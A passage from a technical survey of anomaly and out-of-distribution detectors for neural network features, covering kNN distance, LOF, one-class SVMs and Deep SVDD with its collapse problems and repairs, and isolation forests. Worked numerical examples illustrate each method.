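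The method still makes assumptions about the anomalies and distance. The assumption about anomalies is explicit in the paper's Theorem 6.1, which connects the kNN rule to the best possible detector.

1. A share ε of the inputs is OOD. Let p_in be the density of normal features and p_out the density of OOD features.
2. By Bayes' rule, an input with features z is normal with probability

   P(normal | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)].

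The ideal detector accepts the input when this probability is at least some chosen level β. Because p_out is unknown, Sun and colleagues assume that it equals a constant c₀ wherever p_in is below a cut-off, and zero elsewhere. They then replace p_in with the kNN estimate p̂.

Under these conditions, the detector accepts exactly those inputs for which

r_k(z) ≤ [ (1 − β)(1 − ε) k / (β ε c n c₀) ]^(1/(m−1)).

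The estimated probability of being normal is 1 where normal data are dense, because OOD inputs never occur there. Where normal data are sparse, p_out is constant, so the probability depends only on p̂. The proof sets the cut-off in step 3 so that the probability in the sparse region stays below β. The ideal rule then reduces to a single threshold on density, which the density formula converts to a threshold on distance.

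In the running example, suppose half of the inputs are OOD (ε = 0.5), the detector should accept an input when it is at least 75% likely to be normal (β = 0.75), and c₀ = 0.2. The threshold is (0.25 × 0.5 × 2) / (0.75 × 0.5 × 2 × 5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.33, so the detector accepts A at 0.087 and rejects B at 0.601.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Spreading the anomalies evenly is a strong assumption about where they fall, although Sun and colleagues present it as a way to express total ignorance about OOD data. Suppose that p_in is 0.2 and p_out is 0.5 at one point, and that p_in is 0.1 and p_out is 0.02 at another. With ε = 0.5, the probability that an input is OOD is 0.5/0.7, or 71%, at the first point and 0.02/0.12, or 17%, at the second. A kNN detector still gives the second point the higher anomaly score, because normal data are sparser there. This can happen whenever anomalies gather close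 to normal data, as near-OOD inputs tend to do and as an attacker would want.

The theorem also concerns a rule built from estimated densities, so its practical value depends on the quality of the estimate. Sun and colleagues cite a result that the expected error shrinks at a rate governed by

(k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + √(1/k).

The first term reflects the size of the ball, since density may vary inside it, and the second reflects the small number of neighbors. For CIFAR-10, with k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512, the first term is 0.987 and the second is 0.14. Ten times as many reference images would lower the first term only to 0.982. The result therefore guarantees almost nothing for features that vary in all 512 dimensions. The method may still do well because network features vary in far fewer directions, and because the detector only needs to get the order of the scores right.

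Euclidean distance also treats a difference of a given size as equally important in every direction. Suppose the reference points lie at 0, 10, 20, …, 100 on the first feature and stay within 0.1 of zero on the second. A normal input at (45, 0) is about 5 away from its nearest neighbor. An input at (50, 3) is only about 3 away, even though its second feature is at least 30 times as large as any in the reference set. With k = 1, the detector therefore ranks the normal input as more unusual.

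With unlimited data this problem would disappear, because normal points would fill in the first direction and the normal input's distance would shrink to nearly zero. Real reference sets are never that dense in hundreds of dimensions. Dividing each feature by its spread helps in this example, and Mahalanobis distance does something similar for combinations of features. But after this rescaling, a feature that hardly varies and carries only noise counts as much as the others.

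### Clusters of unequal density

A single distance threshold also assumes that all normal clusters are about equally tight. Knorr and Ng made the same assumption in the 1990s when they defined an outlier as a point that is more than a fixed distance from at least a given percentage of the data. This is the kNN rule in another form, because if fewer than k points lie within the fixed distance, the k-th neighbor lies beyond it. A later method ranked points by their distance to the k-th neighbor.

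*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) showed how such rules can fail. Its example has 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight cluster, and a stray point just outside the tight one. If the points in the loose cluster are farther from each other than the stray is from the tight cluster, no setting of the Knorr and Ng rule flags the stray without also flagging points in the loose cluster. Network features may well have this structure, for instance when a classifier has learned one uniform class and one varied class.

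Their remedy, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbors. It uses three quantities.

- The reachability distance from p to a neighbor o is reach(p, o) = max{r_k(o), d(p, o)}, where d is ordinary distance and r_k(o) is the distance from o to its own k-th neighbor. Taking the maximum smooths out random differences between points that are very close to o.
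- The local reachability density lrd(p) is 1 divided by the average of reach(p, o) over the k nearest neighbors of p.
- The local outlier factor is the average density of the neighbors relative to the point's own:

LOF(p) = (1/k) · Σ lrd(o) / lrd(p), summed over the k nearest neighbors o of p.

A value near 1 means that the area around p is about as dense as the areas around its neighbors. Breunig and colleagues prove bounds on the LOF of points deep inside a cluster. For example, if the reachability distances in the cluster range from 8 to 10, in any unit, the LOF of such a point is between 0.8 and 1.25.

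For a small example on a line, take a tight cluster at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a loose one at 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, and k = 2. A new point at 7 has neighbors at 4 and 3. Its reachability distances to them are 3 and 4, so its density is 1/3.5 ≈ 0.29. The points at 4 and 3 both have a density of 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67. The LOF is 0.67/0.29 ≈ 2.3. The same calculation for two other points gives:

| New point | Position | kNN distance | LOF |
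|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Just outside the tight cluster | 4 | 2.3 |
| 125 | Inside the loose cluster | 5 | 0.8 |
| 155 | Outside the loose cluster | 25 | 1.5 |

By kNN distance, the ordinary point at 125 looks more unusual than the stray at 7. LOF puts these two in the right order.

LOF has nevertheless done worse than plain kNN distance in direct comparisons on network features. Its average FPR95 was 40%, against 11% for kNN, on Sun and colleagues' contrastive CIFAR-10 features, and 71% against 44% in Bukhsh and Saeed's audio tests. Both methods can compare inputs with the whole training set, so this access is unlikely to explain kNN's advantage, as Bukhsh and Saeed suggest it does. Three features of LOF's definition are more likely causes.

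The correction may be unnecessary because contrastive training already makes the classes compact. If all clusters are about equally tight, dividing by the neighbors' density adds noise without removing any error.

LOF also gives lower scores to outliers in sparse regions. In the table, the point at 155 is much farther from any normal example than the point at 7, but it gets a lower LOF because its neighbors are far apart too. Many OOD inputs probably land in such regions, close to a few atypical training images that are themselves isolated, and would then get an LOF not far above 1.

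Duplicates cause the opposite error. If a reference point has k or more exact copies, its reachability distances are all zero and its density is infinite. Near-copies produce very large densities, so a normal input slightly away from them gets a very high LOF. Breunig and colleagues assume there are no duplicates, and suggest counting only neighbors at distinct positions if there are. Duplicates are common in practice, for instance among prompts written from a template, so removing them before fitting LOF is worthwhile. The tests on models with two ways of answering address whether LOF suits language models.

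### From data tables to network features

Early nearest-neighbor detectors worked on databases such as records of electronic commerce. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, by Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), applied the method to features from a deep network. Sun and colleagues place it among methods that treat all normal data as a single class, whereas their own network must also sort normal inputs into many classes. Their claim to be the first to show that kNN distance works for OOD detection refers to this many-class setting.

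Most refinements since then have kept the distance and changed the features. One of them, ReAct, clips unusually large activations before computing distances. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023) describes it as a way to reduce overconfidence in a network's output. It also lowered kNN's average FPR95 from 38% to 26% on the contrastive ImageNet network. This may be because, without clipping, a few huge entries determine the direction of the whole vector after scaling. If those entries are also large for some normal class, an OOD input can end up close to that class by accident. Clipping would make this less likely, though it also removes one of the ways in which OOD inputs differ from normal ones.

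*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) addresses classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, which distort the features that a detector relies on. The method corrects the training loss for the wrong labels and cleans the features with a low-rank decomposition, which keeps a small number of dominant patterns. The detector then scales the cleaned training features to length one, stores them, and scores new inputs by the distance to the k-th closest, as in the original algorithm. A larger k would not fix the distorted features, because it protects only against a few bad reference points, and wrong labels can shift the features of every input.

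## Drawing a boundary around normal data: one-class SVMs and Deep SVDD

A kNN detector compares each new input with stored examples. A boundary method instead fits a closed surface around most of the reference set once, then flags inputs that fall outside it. One-class SVMs and the closely related SVDD (support vector data description) shape this surface with a fixed measure of similarity. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map the data so that a sphere can serve as the boundary.

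### The two classical objectives

The measure of similarity is a kernel, a function k(z, z′) of two feature vectors. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which Perera, Oza and Patel (2021), in *One-Class Classification*, write as

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²).

The similarity equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how fast it falls. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ.

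Such a kernel is also an inner product in another space, k(z, z′) = ⟨Φ(z), Φ(z′)⟩ for some map Φ. The methods need only these inner products, so they don't have to compute Φ. A flat or round surface in that space can correspond to a complicated curved surface in the original feature space.

Schölkopf and colleagues proposed the one-class SVM in 2001. In the form that Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, give, it minimizes

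½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, Φ(zᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each of the n reference vectors zᵢ. The symbols have these meanings:

- w is a direction in the kernel's space, and ρ is an offset. Together they define a plane at distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin.
- ξᵢ is the slack of the i-th reference vector. It is zero if the vector lies beyond the plane, and otherwise measures how far it falls short.
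- ν, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets the price of slack.

The solution is the plane farthest from the origin that still keeps most reference vectors on its far side. A new input is anomalous if ⟨w, Φ(z)⟩ < ρ, so ρ − ⟨w, Φ(z)⟩ can serve as its anomaly score.

SVDD, which Tax and Duin published in 2004, uses a sphere with center c and radius R in place of the plane. It minimizes

R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

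subject to ‖Φ(zᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0. The sphere should be small, and reference vectors outside it cost slack.

With a Gaussian kernel the two methods give the same detector. Every vector has similarity 1 to itself, so every Φ(z) has length one, and

‖Φ(z) − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2⟨c, Φ(z)⟩.

All the mapped vectors lie on a sphere of radius one, so the closer a vector is to the center of a second sphere, the larger its inner product with that center. A plane can therefore cut off exactly the same part of the unit sphere as the second sphere does.

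### What ν controls

With 1,000 reference vectors and ν = 0.05, νn is 50. Shrinking R² by a small amount δ lowers the first term of the SVDD objective by δ and raises the penalty by δ/50 for each vector outside the sphere. Shrinking R² therefore lowers the objective as long as fewer than 50 vectors are outside. At the best radius, at most 50 vectors lie outside the sphere, and at least 50 lie on its boundary or outside it.

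The parameter ν is an upper bound on the share of the reference set that falls outside the boundary, and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors, the vectors on or outside the boundary. This is called the ν-property. A builder who suspects that 2% of the reference set is contaminated can set ν to about 0.02 to let the boundary exclude that much. These bounds apply only to the reference set. If the boundary follows the reference vectors too closely, the share of new normal inputs that fall outside it can be far larger than ν.

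The solution has the form w = Σ αᵢΦ(zᵢ), where the weights αᵢ add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(νn). A new input's similarity to normal data is therefore the weighted average Σ αᵢ k(zᵢ, z), in which only support vectors have nonzero weight. Setting ν = 1 makes the running example easy to work out, because no weight may then exceed 1/n, so all of them equal 1/n and the score is the plain mean of the similarities.

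### The kernel width decides what counts as normal

The mean similarities of test points A and B at ν = 1 are as follows, where a low value means unusual.

| Width σ | A, in a cluster | B, in the gap | Ranked as more unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00003 | almost exactly 0 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.449 | 0.005 | B |
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.763 | B, narrowly |
| 2 | 0.923 | 0.934 | A |

At a width of 2, the detector scores the point in the gap, B, as more normal than the point in the cluster, even though the data and ν are unchanged. When all distances are small compared with σ, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖z − z′‖²/2σ², so the mean similarity depends only on the mean squared distance to the reference points. This mean squared distance equals the squared distance to the reference points' average plus a constant. A very wide kernel therefore ranks inputs by their distance to the average, and B is closer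 to the average than the point in the cluster is.

Lowering ν does not help. With a very wide kernel and a small ν, SVDD draws the smallest circle that encloses the five reference points. The center of that circle is 0.36 from B and 0.60 from A.

A width of 0.02 ranks the inputs correctly but gives a useless boundary. Each reference point has a mean similarity of at least 0.2, because its similarity to itself is 1 and it is one of five points in the set. A's mean similarity is only 0.00003, so a boundary that passes through the reference points would reject A, along with nearly every other new normal input.

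### Setting the width without anomalies

Ruff and colleagues chose the width for their one-class SVM by testing its performance on 10% of the test samples, using their labels, and acknowledge that this gave the SVM a small supervised advantage. Someone without labeled anomalies can't choose the width this way. For another baseline, kernel density estimation (KDE), they chose the width with a method that needs only normal data.

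KDE estimates the density at z as the mean similarity to the reference set, divided by a constant that makes the total probability 1. With the same width, it ranks inputs exactly as a one-class SVM does at ν = 1. To choose the width, the builder fits KDE on part of the reference set, computes the average log density at the held-out points, and keeps the width with the highest average. Held-out points get almost no density if the kernel is too narrow, and their density also falls if it is too wide, because the total probability of 1 is spread over regions without data. In the running example, leaving out one reference point at a time gives average log densities of −33.2, −0.1, −2.3 and −3.4 for the four widths in the table, so the builder keeps a width of 0.2.

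A popular shortcut sets σ to the median distance between pairs of reference points. Here that distance is 1.22, which is wide enough that A ranks as more unusual than B. At least half of the pairs span both clusters, so the median reflects the distance between the clusters rather than the spacing within them. The median distance from each point to its nearest neighbor is 0.17, close to the width that works.

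One can also check whether the boundary is too tight by fitting the detector with ν = 0.05 on four fifths of the reference set and measuring the share of the remaining vectors that fall outside. A share far above 5% suggests that the kernel is too narrow, but a share near 5% does not rule out a kernel that is too wide, since a boundary that also encloses the gap will accept held-out normal data just as readily. The width that gives the best density estimate may not rank anomalies best, so it is worth comparing several nearby widths on stand-in anomalies.

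### The cost of the kernel matrix

Training requires the similarity between every pair of reference vectors, and these similarities form the kernel matrix. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries. At four bytes each, they take up 10 gigabytes, a hundred times as much as the 512-number feature vectors. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the matrix would take up 6.6 terabytes. A solver can compute entries as it needs them instead of storing them all, but Ruff and colleagues note that the amount of computation still grows at least with the square of the number of samples unless the solver uses an approximation.

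The finished detector must also store its support vectors, which by the ν-property make up at least a fraction ν of the reference set. At ν = 0.1, a reference set of 50,000 points yields at least 5,000 support vectors. This is less to store than for kNN, which keeps the whole reference set, but kNN doesn't need a kernel matrix. For a large reference set, the easiest way to save memory and computation is to fit the SVM to a random subset.

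### Deep SVDD

Ruff and colleagues designed Deep SVDD to avoid both the fixed kernel and the matrix. It replaces Φ with a neural network f(x; W), where W stands for all the weights, and trains the network to map normal data into a small sphere around c. The soft-boundary objective is

R² + (1/νn) Σ max{0, ‖f(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²} + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²,

which training minimizes over R and W. The first two terms are those of SVDD, with the slack written out. The third is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights in every layer l, and λ sets its strength. The ν-property holds here too, by the same argument about shrinking the radius.

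If the training data contain few or no anomalies, a simpler one-class objective will do:

(1/n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖².

One-Class Deep SVDD has no radius and pulls every training input towards the center. In both versions, the anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance from the center, ‖f(x; W) − c‖². The soft-boundary version can subtract R² from this score so that inputs outside the sphere score above zero. The detector stores only the network's weights, the center and, in the soft-boundary version, the radius.

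Ruff and colleagues train it in these steps.

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, on the normal data. Use the compressing half, without bias terms, as the starting point for f.
2. Run the normal data through f once and fix c at the mean of the outputs.
3. Minimize the objective by gradient descent. They ran 150 passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 100 more at 0.00001.
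4. For the soft-boundary version, hold R fixed while the weights change and solve for it again every five passes. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, set it to the distance that a share 1 − ν of the training outputs stay within.

Ruff and colleagues got similar results with other choices of c, although training was faster and more robust when c was near the initial outputs. *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2019) reports that choosing c by autoencoder pretraining is crucial to performance. Both findings can be true if the pretrained weights matter more than the exact position of c, since Ruff and colleagues started from pretrained weights.

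### Hypersphere collapse

Perera and colleagues say that good features for one-class problems have compactness, meaning that normal inputs have similar features, and descriptiveness, meaning that different kinds of input have different features. Deep SVDD's objective rewards only compactness. A network that maps every input, normal or not, to the center produces perfectly compact features but cannot detect anomalies. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove three propositions about when it is an optimal solution.

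We can show all three with a single-weight network. Let f(x) = wx, let the normal data be x = 1 and x = 2, and fix the center at c = 1. Ignoring weight decay, the best weight is w = 0.6, which gives outputs of 0.6 and 1.2 and a mean squared distance from the center of 0.1. Each of the following design changes lets this distance fall to zero or arbitrarily close to it.

If training can also move the center c, it can put every output on the center by setting both the weights w and c to zero. Any network whose weights are all zero gives the same output c₀ for every input, and these weights are optimal whenever c = c₀. The builder therefore has to fix c at a value other than c₀. In a bias-free network with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero and keep positive ones), c₀ is zero, so c must be nonzero.

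A network with bias terms can produce the same output for every input. For example, f(x) = wx + b outputs 1 for every x when w = 0 and b = 1. In a deep network, a bias in one hidden layer is enough. If that layer's weights go to zero, its output is constant, and the later layers can map that constant to the center c.

A unit with a bounded activation can saturate and act as a bias. For example, let f(x) = v·s(wx), where s is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1. With w = 100 and v = 1, the output is almost exactly 1 for both inputs. This can happen whenever some feature has the same sign in all the data and the activation has a bound other than zero. ReLU's only bound is zero, and a unit stuck at zero contributes nothing. Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023), in *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, reverse this rule and recommend bounded activations,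 so the original proof is the better guide.

Following all three rules does not guarantee that Deep SVDD will avoid collapse, because the propositions don't describe how training behaves when they don't apply. Chong and colleagues saw standard Deep SVDD, with every restriction in place, collapse to a single point at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1. At a low learning rate, a version with bias terms and no added protection against collapse had an AUROC of 0.677 on CIFAR-10, against 0.679 for the standard version. They kept the model from the epoch that did best on a validation set, which hides any later collapse. Someone without validation anomalies can instead monitor the variance of the outputs and stop training if it approaches zero.

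### The original results

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They made one class normal at a time, trained on its 5,000 or so images, and treated the other nine classes as anomalies. They also tested it on German stop signs, where the anomalies were adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered to make a classifier misread them. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the ten classes for the first two:

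| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.913 | 0.648 | 0.675 |
| KDE | 0.869 | 0.649 | 0.605 |
| Isolation forest | 0.923 | 0.555 | 0.738 |
| Autoencoder, scored by reconstruction error | 0.897 | 0.594 | 0.791 |
| AnoGAN, which looks for the closest image a generative network can produce | 0.913 | 0.618 | training failed |
| Deep SVDD, soft boundary | 0.935 | 0.633 | 0.778 |
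| Deep SVDD, one-class | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.803 |

Deep SVDD has a clear advantage on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 its one-class version performs about as well as two methods that use no neural network. The one-class SVM, KDE and isolation forest worked on pixels, after PCA had reduced the number of dimensions. KDE did best on deer, frogs and trucks, where the images share a global layout or color, such as a street below and sky above. Ruff and colleagues take this to mean that the network's architecture has to suit the data.

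The stop-sign result is the weakest evidence of the three. The test set had 270 normal signs and only 20 adversarial ones, and Deep SVDD's lead of 0.012 over the autoencoder is less than half the spread between repeated runs. Deep SVDD also gave some of its highest scores to unaltered signs that were badly cropped or photographed from an odd angle, which suggests that it detected unusual images in general, including some attacks.

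### A separate network, or a head on the monitored model

In all of these experiments, Deep SVDD trained its own network on images. As with a separate encoder, the score it gives an input doesn't depend on which model later processes that input.

To monitor a particular model, the builder can freeze it, record its features z at a chosen layer, and train a small network, or head, f(z; W) on them. The objectives are the same, with z in place of x. A one-layer head that turns 4,096 features into 128 numbers has about 524,000 weights and takes about 2 megabytes. The builder can't fine-tune the monitored model itself on the Deep SVDD objective, because that would change the computation being monitored. Fine-tuning a copy avoids this, but the copy's features drift away from the original's.

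Results on images suggest that good features can matter more than a trained boundary. Chong and colleagues gave a one-class SVM the features of a pretrained ResNet-18 and compared it with Deep SVDD fine-tuned from the same network. With one CIFAR-10 class as normal, the SVM had an average AUROC of 0.753 and Deep SVDD 0.679. On PCA-reduced pixels, the same SVM reached only 0.616. The order reversed when all ten classes were normal and the anomalies were CIFAR-10 pictures with a random stroke drawn across them: 0.667 for the SVM and 0.857 for Deep SVDD. They attribute part of the weakness of frozen features to the network's pooling layer, which averages or discards local detail that such anomalies depend on. (In both tests Deep SVDD had the benefit of a validation set for choosing when to stop.)

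Two problems are specific to heads. The first is that a head can miss anomalies in features that never vary in the reference set. If a feature is always zero on normal inputs, its weights have no effect on the training loss, and only weight decay changes them, slowly shrinking them towards zero. An anomaly with a large value in that feature then moves the head's output only through what remains of the initial weights. Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, counts deviations in low-variance directions most heavily.

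The second problem comes from subtracting the mean, which is otherwise a sensible way to prepare features. For a linear head without biases, f(z) = Wz, the mean squared distance from the center on features whose mean is exactly zero is

(1/n) Σ ‖Wzᵢ‖² + ‖c‖².

The loss is smallest when W maps every reference vector to zero, whatever the center is, so the head collapses even though it follows all three rules. Leaving the mean in the features or adding a hidden ReLU layer removes this particular cause of collapse.

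### One center for several clusters

Deep SVDD's sphere has one center, but the normal data for a classifier or a language model usually form many clusters. In the running example, Deep SVDD with the features left unchanged would fix the center c at their mean, which is 0.481 from A and 0.320 from B, so it would make the same mistake as the SVM with the wide kernel.

Training can fix this if the network can bring the clusters together. For example, suppose a linear head multiplies the two features by a 2 × 2 matrix, and c stays at the original mean, (0.550, 0.500). Without weight decay, the one-class objective has an exact solution, the matrix with rows (0.460, 0.580) and (0.418, 0.527). The five reference points are then between 0.005 and 0.12 from the center, while A is at 0.06 and B is at 0.26, so the order is now correct.

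The head achieved this by discarding information. Its matrix maps the whole plane onto a line, which sends many different inputs to the same point. If the features were not scaled to length one, the vector (0.427, 0.610), which points in the same direction as B and is about three quarters as long, would land on the center and get the lowest possible score. With more clusters, the head has to discard more to put them all in one place. A one-class SVM with a suitable width, or kNN distance, can leave the clusters where they are.

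### Empty space inside the sphere

Even with a single cluster, the inside of the sphere may contain regions that no normal input ever reaches. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Orthogonal Hypersphere Compression for Anomaly Detection*, call attention to the soap-bubble effect. If d output features are independent standard Gaussians, then for any t ≥ 0 a normal input lies at least

√(d − 2√(dt))

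from the center with a probability of at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ. With d = 512 and t = 5, more than 99% of normal inputs are over 20 units from the center. An anomaly that lands near the center gets a lower score than any of them, although it resembles none of them. The outputs of a trained network need not be Gaussian, but Zhang and colleagues extend the result to outputs that a sufficiently smooth function can turn into Gaussians, and they show anomalies near the center in a real dataset of molecules.

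Sparsity adds to the problem. A thousand normal points in a ball of radius 5 average 12.7 per unit of volume in two dimensions, 0.06 in five, and fewer than 0.0001 in ten. Most of the space classified as normal therefore has no example nearby. Xiao and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on thyroid patients' records and found large empty regions inside the sphere even in two dimensions. Shrinking the sphere to remove them would have pushed many normal patients outside.

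Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They add a layer that makes the output features uncorrelated and equal in variance, because the data otherwise tend to form an ellipsoid that a sphere fits badly. They then replace the ball with a shell between two radii and score an input at distance r from the center by

(r − r_max)(r − r_min).

The score is negative within the shell and positive on either side of it. In the 512-dimensional example, a shell from 21.5 to 23.8 holds about 90% of normal inputs. A typical normal input at distance 22.6 from the center scores −1.3, an input at 30 scores 53, and an input at the center scores 512. Xiao and colleagues train the network to spread normal data evenly over a chosen shape while a second network reconstructs the inputs, which discourages the first from discarding information. Of the four shapes they tried, the surface of a sphere usually worked best.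 A shell excludes the empty region around the center, but parts of the shell can also contain no normal data.

### Repairs for collapse

Removing biases and fixing the center limits what the network can learn, so researchers have since looked for other safeguards. *MADCluster* (2025) makes this criticism and describes methods that update the center during training. One alternates between training an autoencoder with the center c fixed and adjusting c with the network fixed. Another, for time series, uses several spheres at several time scales, which also relaxes the assumption of a single center.

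Chong and colleagues kept the Deep SVDD objective and added a penalty. One version adds a layer that must predict random labels, redrawn at every step. The labels are unpredictable, but training on them disturbs the features enough to make them less likely to collapse to one point. The other penalizes the network when the variance of its outputs within a batch falls below a threshold that shrinks during training. Random labels raised the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.686 with one CIFAR-10 class as normal and from 0.857 to 0.913 on the pictures with strokes. The variance penalty had little effect on either score. Both versions still collapsed at high learning rates.

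Normalizing flows offer a stronger safeguard. A flow is an invertible network whose output has the same dimension as its input, so two inputs never share an output. *OneFlow* (2020) uses a flow to compute the volume of the normal region in the original input space, and *Flow-based SVDD for anomaly detection* (2021) uses one that preserves volume. In both cases, shrinking the sphere has to shrink a real region of inputs, so the network cannot meet its training objective by mapping every input to one point.

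Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, show how close this is to Deep SVDD. A flow gives each input a density equal to the density of its output times |det J|, the factor by which the flow stretches volume around that input. Suppose that the factor is the same everywhere and that the outputs should follow a Gaussian with mean c and variance ½ in each direction. Maximizing the likelihood of the training data then means minimizing

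(1/n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − ln |det J|.

This is the one-class Deep SVDD objective with a different second term. As the network approaches collapse, |det J| goes to zero and −ln |det J| goes to infinity. In the single-weight example, with a bias now allowed, the best weight is √2 instead of 0, and the two normal points stay 1.41 apart.

The constant factor also guarantees that inputs less likely under the flow's learned density land farther from the center. Deep SVDD's objective does not guarantee this. Abu Zaid and colleagues prove it with a counterexample, a mapping that sends an input x to a distance of 1/(α‖x‖) from the center. For standard Gaussian data in d > 2 dimensions, the loss is 1/(α²(d − 2)), which approaches zero as α grows, but less likely inputs always land closer to the center. With d = 10 and α = 10, the loss is 0.00125. A typical input, about 3.2 from the origin, lands 0.03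 from the center, while an extreme outlier, 30 from the origin, lands 0.003 from the center.

The proof identifies a possible problem with the objective but does not describe how trained detectors behave. A bias-free ReLU network could not compute this mapping, because doubling its input doubles its output. But in an experiment on artificial data with up to 128 dimensions, only the flow with a constant stretching factor consistently placed lower-density points farther from the center. Deep SVDD's ordering was badly wrong even in two dimensions.

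Abu Zaid and colleagues also tested the constant factor on frozen features from pretrained image networks, which is similar to putting a head on a monitored model. They took three flow-based detectors of defects in industrial products and made the stretching factor constant in each. On one collection of product photographs, the average AUROC of the least stable detector rose from 0.725 to 0.908, and its spread between runs fell from 0.128 to 0.011. The average AUROCs of the other two changed by less than 0.02, but their results also varied less between runs. The experiment compared flows only with other flows, so it doesn't show that a flow would beat a Deep SVDD head on the same features. A flow must also have as many outputs as inputs, and because it pushes normal data towards a high-dimensional Gaussian, most of that data again ends up in a thin shell far from the center, like a soap bubble.

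Labeled anomalies also help prevent the network from mapping every input to the center, because the loss penalizes anomalies that land there. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, draw two spheres around one center, with squared radii R² and R² + ρ². Training penalizes normal inputs outside the inner sphere and anomalies inside the outer one, and makes the gap between the spheres as wide as possible. The method learns the center and radii along with the network's weights. The decision boundary lies outside the inner sphere, so it keeps a positive radius even if the normal data shrink to a point.

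Their average AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 0.834, against 0.648 for Deep SVDD, but the two numbers are not comparable. The new method trained on 10% of the abnormal data, drawn from the same classes as the test anomalies, while the Deep SVDD figures match those that Ruff and colleagues published in 2018 for training only on normal data. Labels alone can account for much of such a gap. When Chong and colleagues gave Deep SVDD examples from one of the nine anomalous classes, its average rose from 0.679 to 0.809. It is also unclear how many labeled anomalies are enough to prevent collapse. *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* points out that the evidence that they prevent it was only empirical and did not establish a minimum number.

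## Scoring by how easily a point is isolated: isolation forests

Unlike the detectors covered so far, an isolation forest does not use a distance or similarity between feature vectors. It cuts the reference set at random into smaller and smaller pieces, and gives a high anomaly score to inputs that end up alone after only a few cuts. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) presented it as an alternative to methods that build a profile of normal data and flag whatever does not fit.

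### Building the trees

The forest is a collection of binary trees. The builder grows each one as follows.

1. Draw a small random subsample of the reference features, typically 256 vectors.
2. Pick one coordinate at random.
3. Pick a cut at random between the smallest and largest values that the current group of vectors has on that coordinate.
4. Divide the group at the cut, and repeat steps 2 and 3 in each part.
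5. Stop when a part holds a single vector or several identical ones, or when the tree reaches a depth limit, usually 8 for a subsample of 256.

Once the trees are grown, a new input follows the cuts from the top of each tree to the end of a branch. The number of cuts it passes is its path length in that tree, h(x). Lecture slides from the University of Bucharest reproduce an example from the 2008 paper in which a normal point takes 12 random cuts to isolate and an anomaly takes 4. If the depth limit stops a branch while it still holds several vectors, the original method adds to h(x) an estimate of the further cuts needed to isolate them.

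One tree is too random to be useful, so the detector averages over many. *IsolationForest* in Weka, a machine learning toolkit, defaults to 100 trees.

### From path length to anomaly score

Utkin, Ageev and Konstantinov (2022), in *Improved Anomaly Detection by Using the Attention-Based Isolation Forest*, write the score of an input x as

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)),

where E[h(x)] is the average path length over all trees, n is the size of the subsample, and

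c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, with H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i.

The constant c(n) is the expected path length in a random tree on n points, so an input with a mean path length equal to c(n) scores 0.5. For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.2, so an input with a mean path length of 5 scores 0.71 and one with a mean path length of 15 scores 0.36. Utkin and colleagues note that the original method flags any input that scores above 0.5.

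Software often replaces H(i) with ln(i) + 0.5772. This makes no practical difference at 256 points, but for n = 5 it gives 2.33 instead of the exact 2.57.

The running example has only five reference points, so every tree can use all of them. The two coordinates are x and y, and we consider two trees that both start by cutting x at 0.5. This cut separates reference points 4 and 5 from points 1, 2 and 3. The test points, A at (0.966, 0.259) and B at (0.574, 0.819), both fall on the same side as points 1, 2 and 3.

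| Tree | Second cut | Path length of A | Path length of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y at 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | y at 0.3 | 3 | 2 |

In tree 1, the second cut leaves reference point 3 alone on the upper side, and both test points land there. In tree 2, B again lands with point 3, but A falls on the lower side with points 1 and 2, which need one more cut to separate. The mean path lengths are 2.5 for A and 2 for B. With c(5) = 2.567, A scores 0.509 and B scores 0.583.

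B correctly scores higher than A, but the margin is small, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag both. Averaging over all possible trees gives mean path lengths of about 2.75 for A and 2.36 for B, and scores of 0.475 and 0.529, so a large forest would flag only B.

### What small subsamples save and cost

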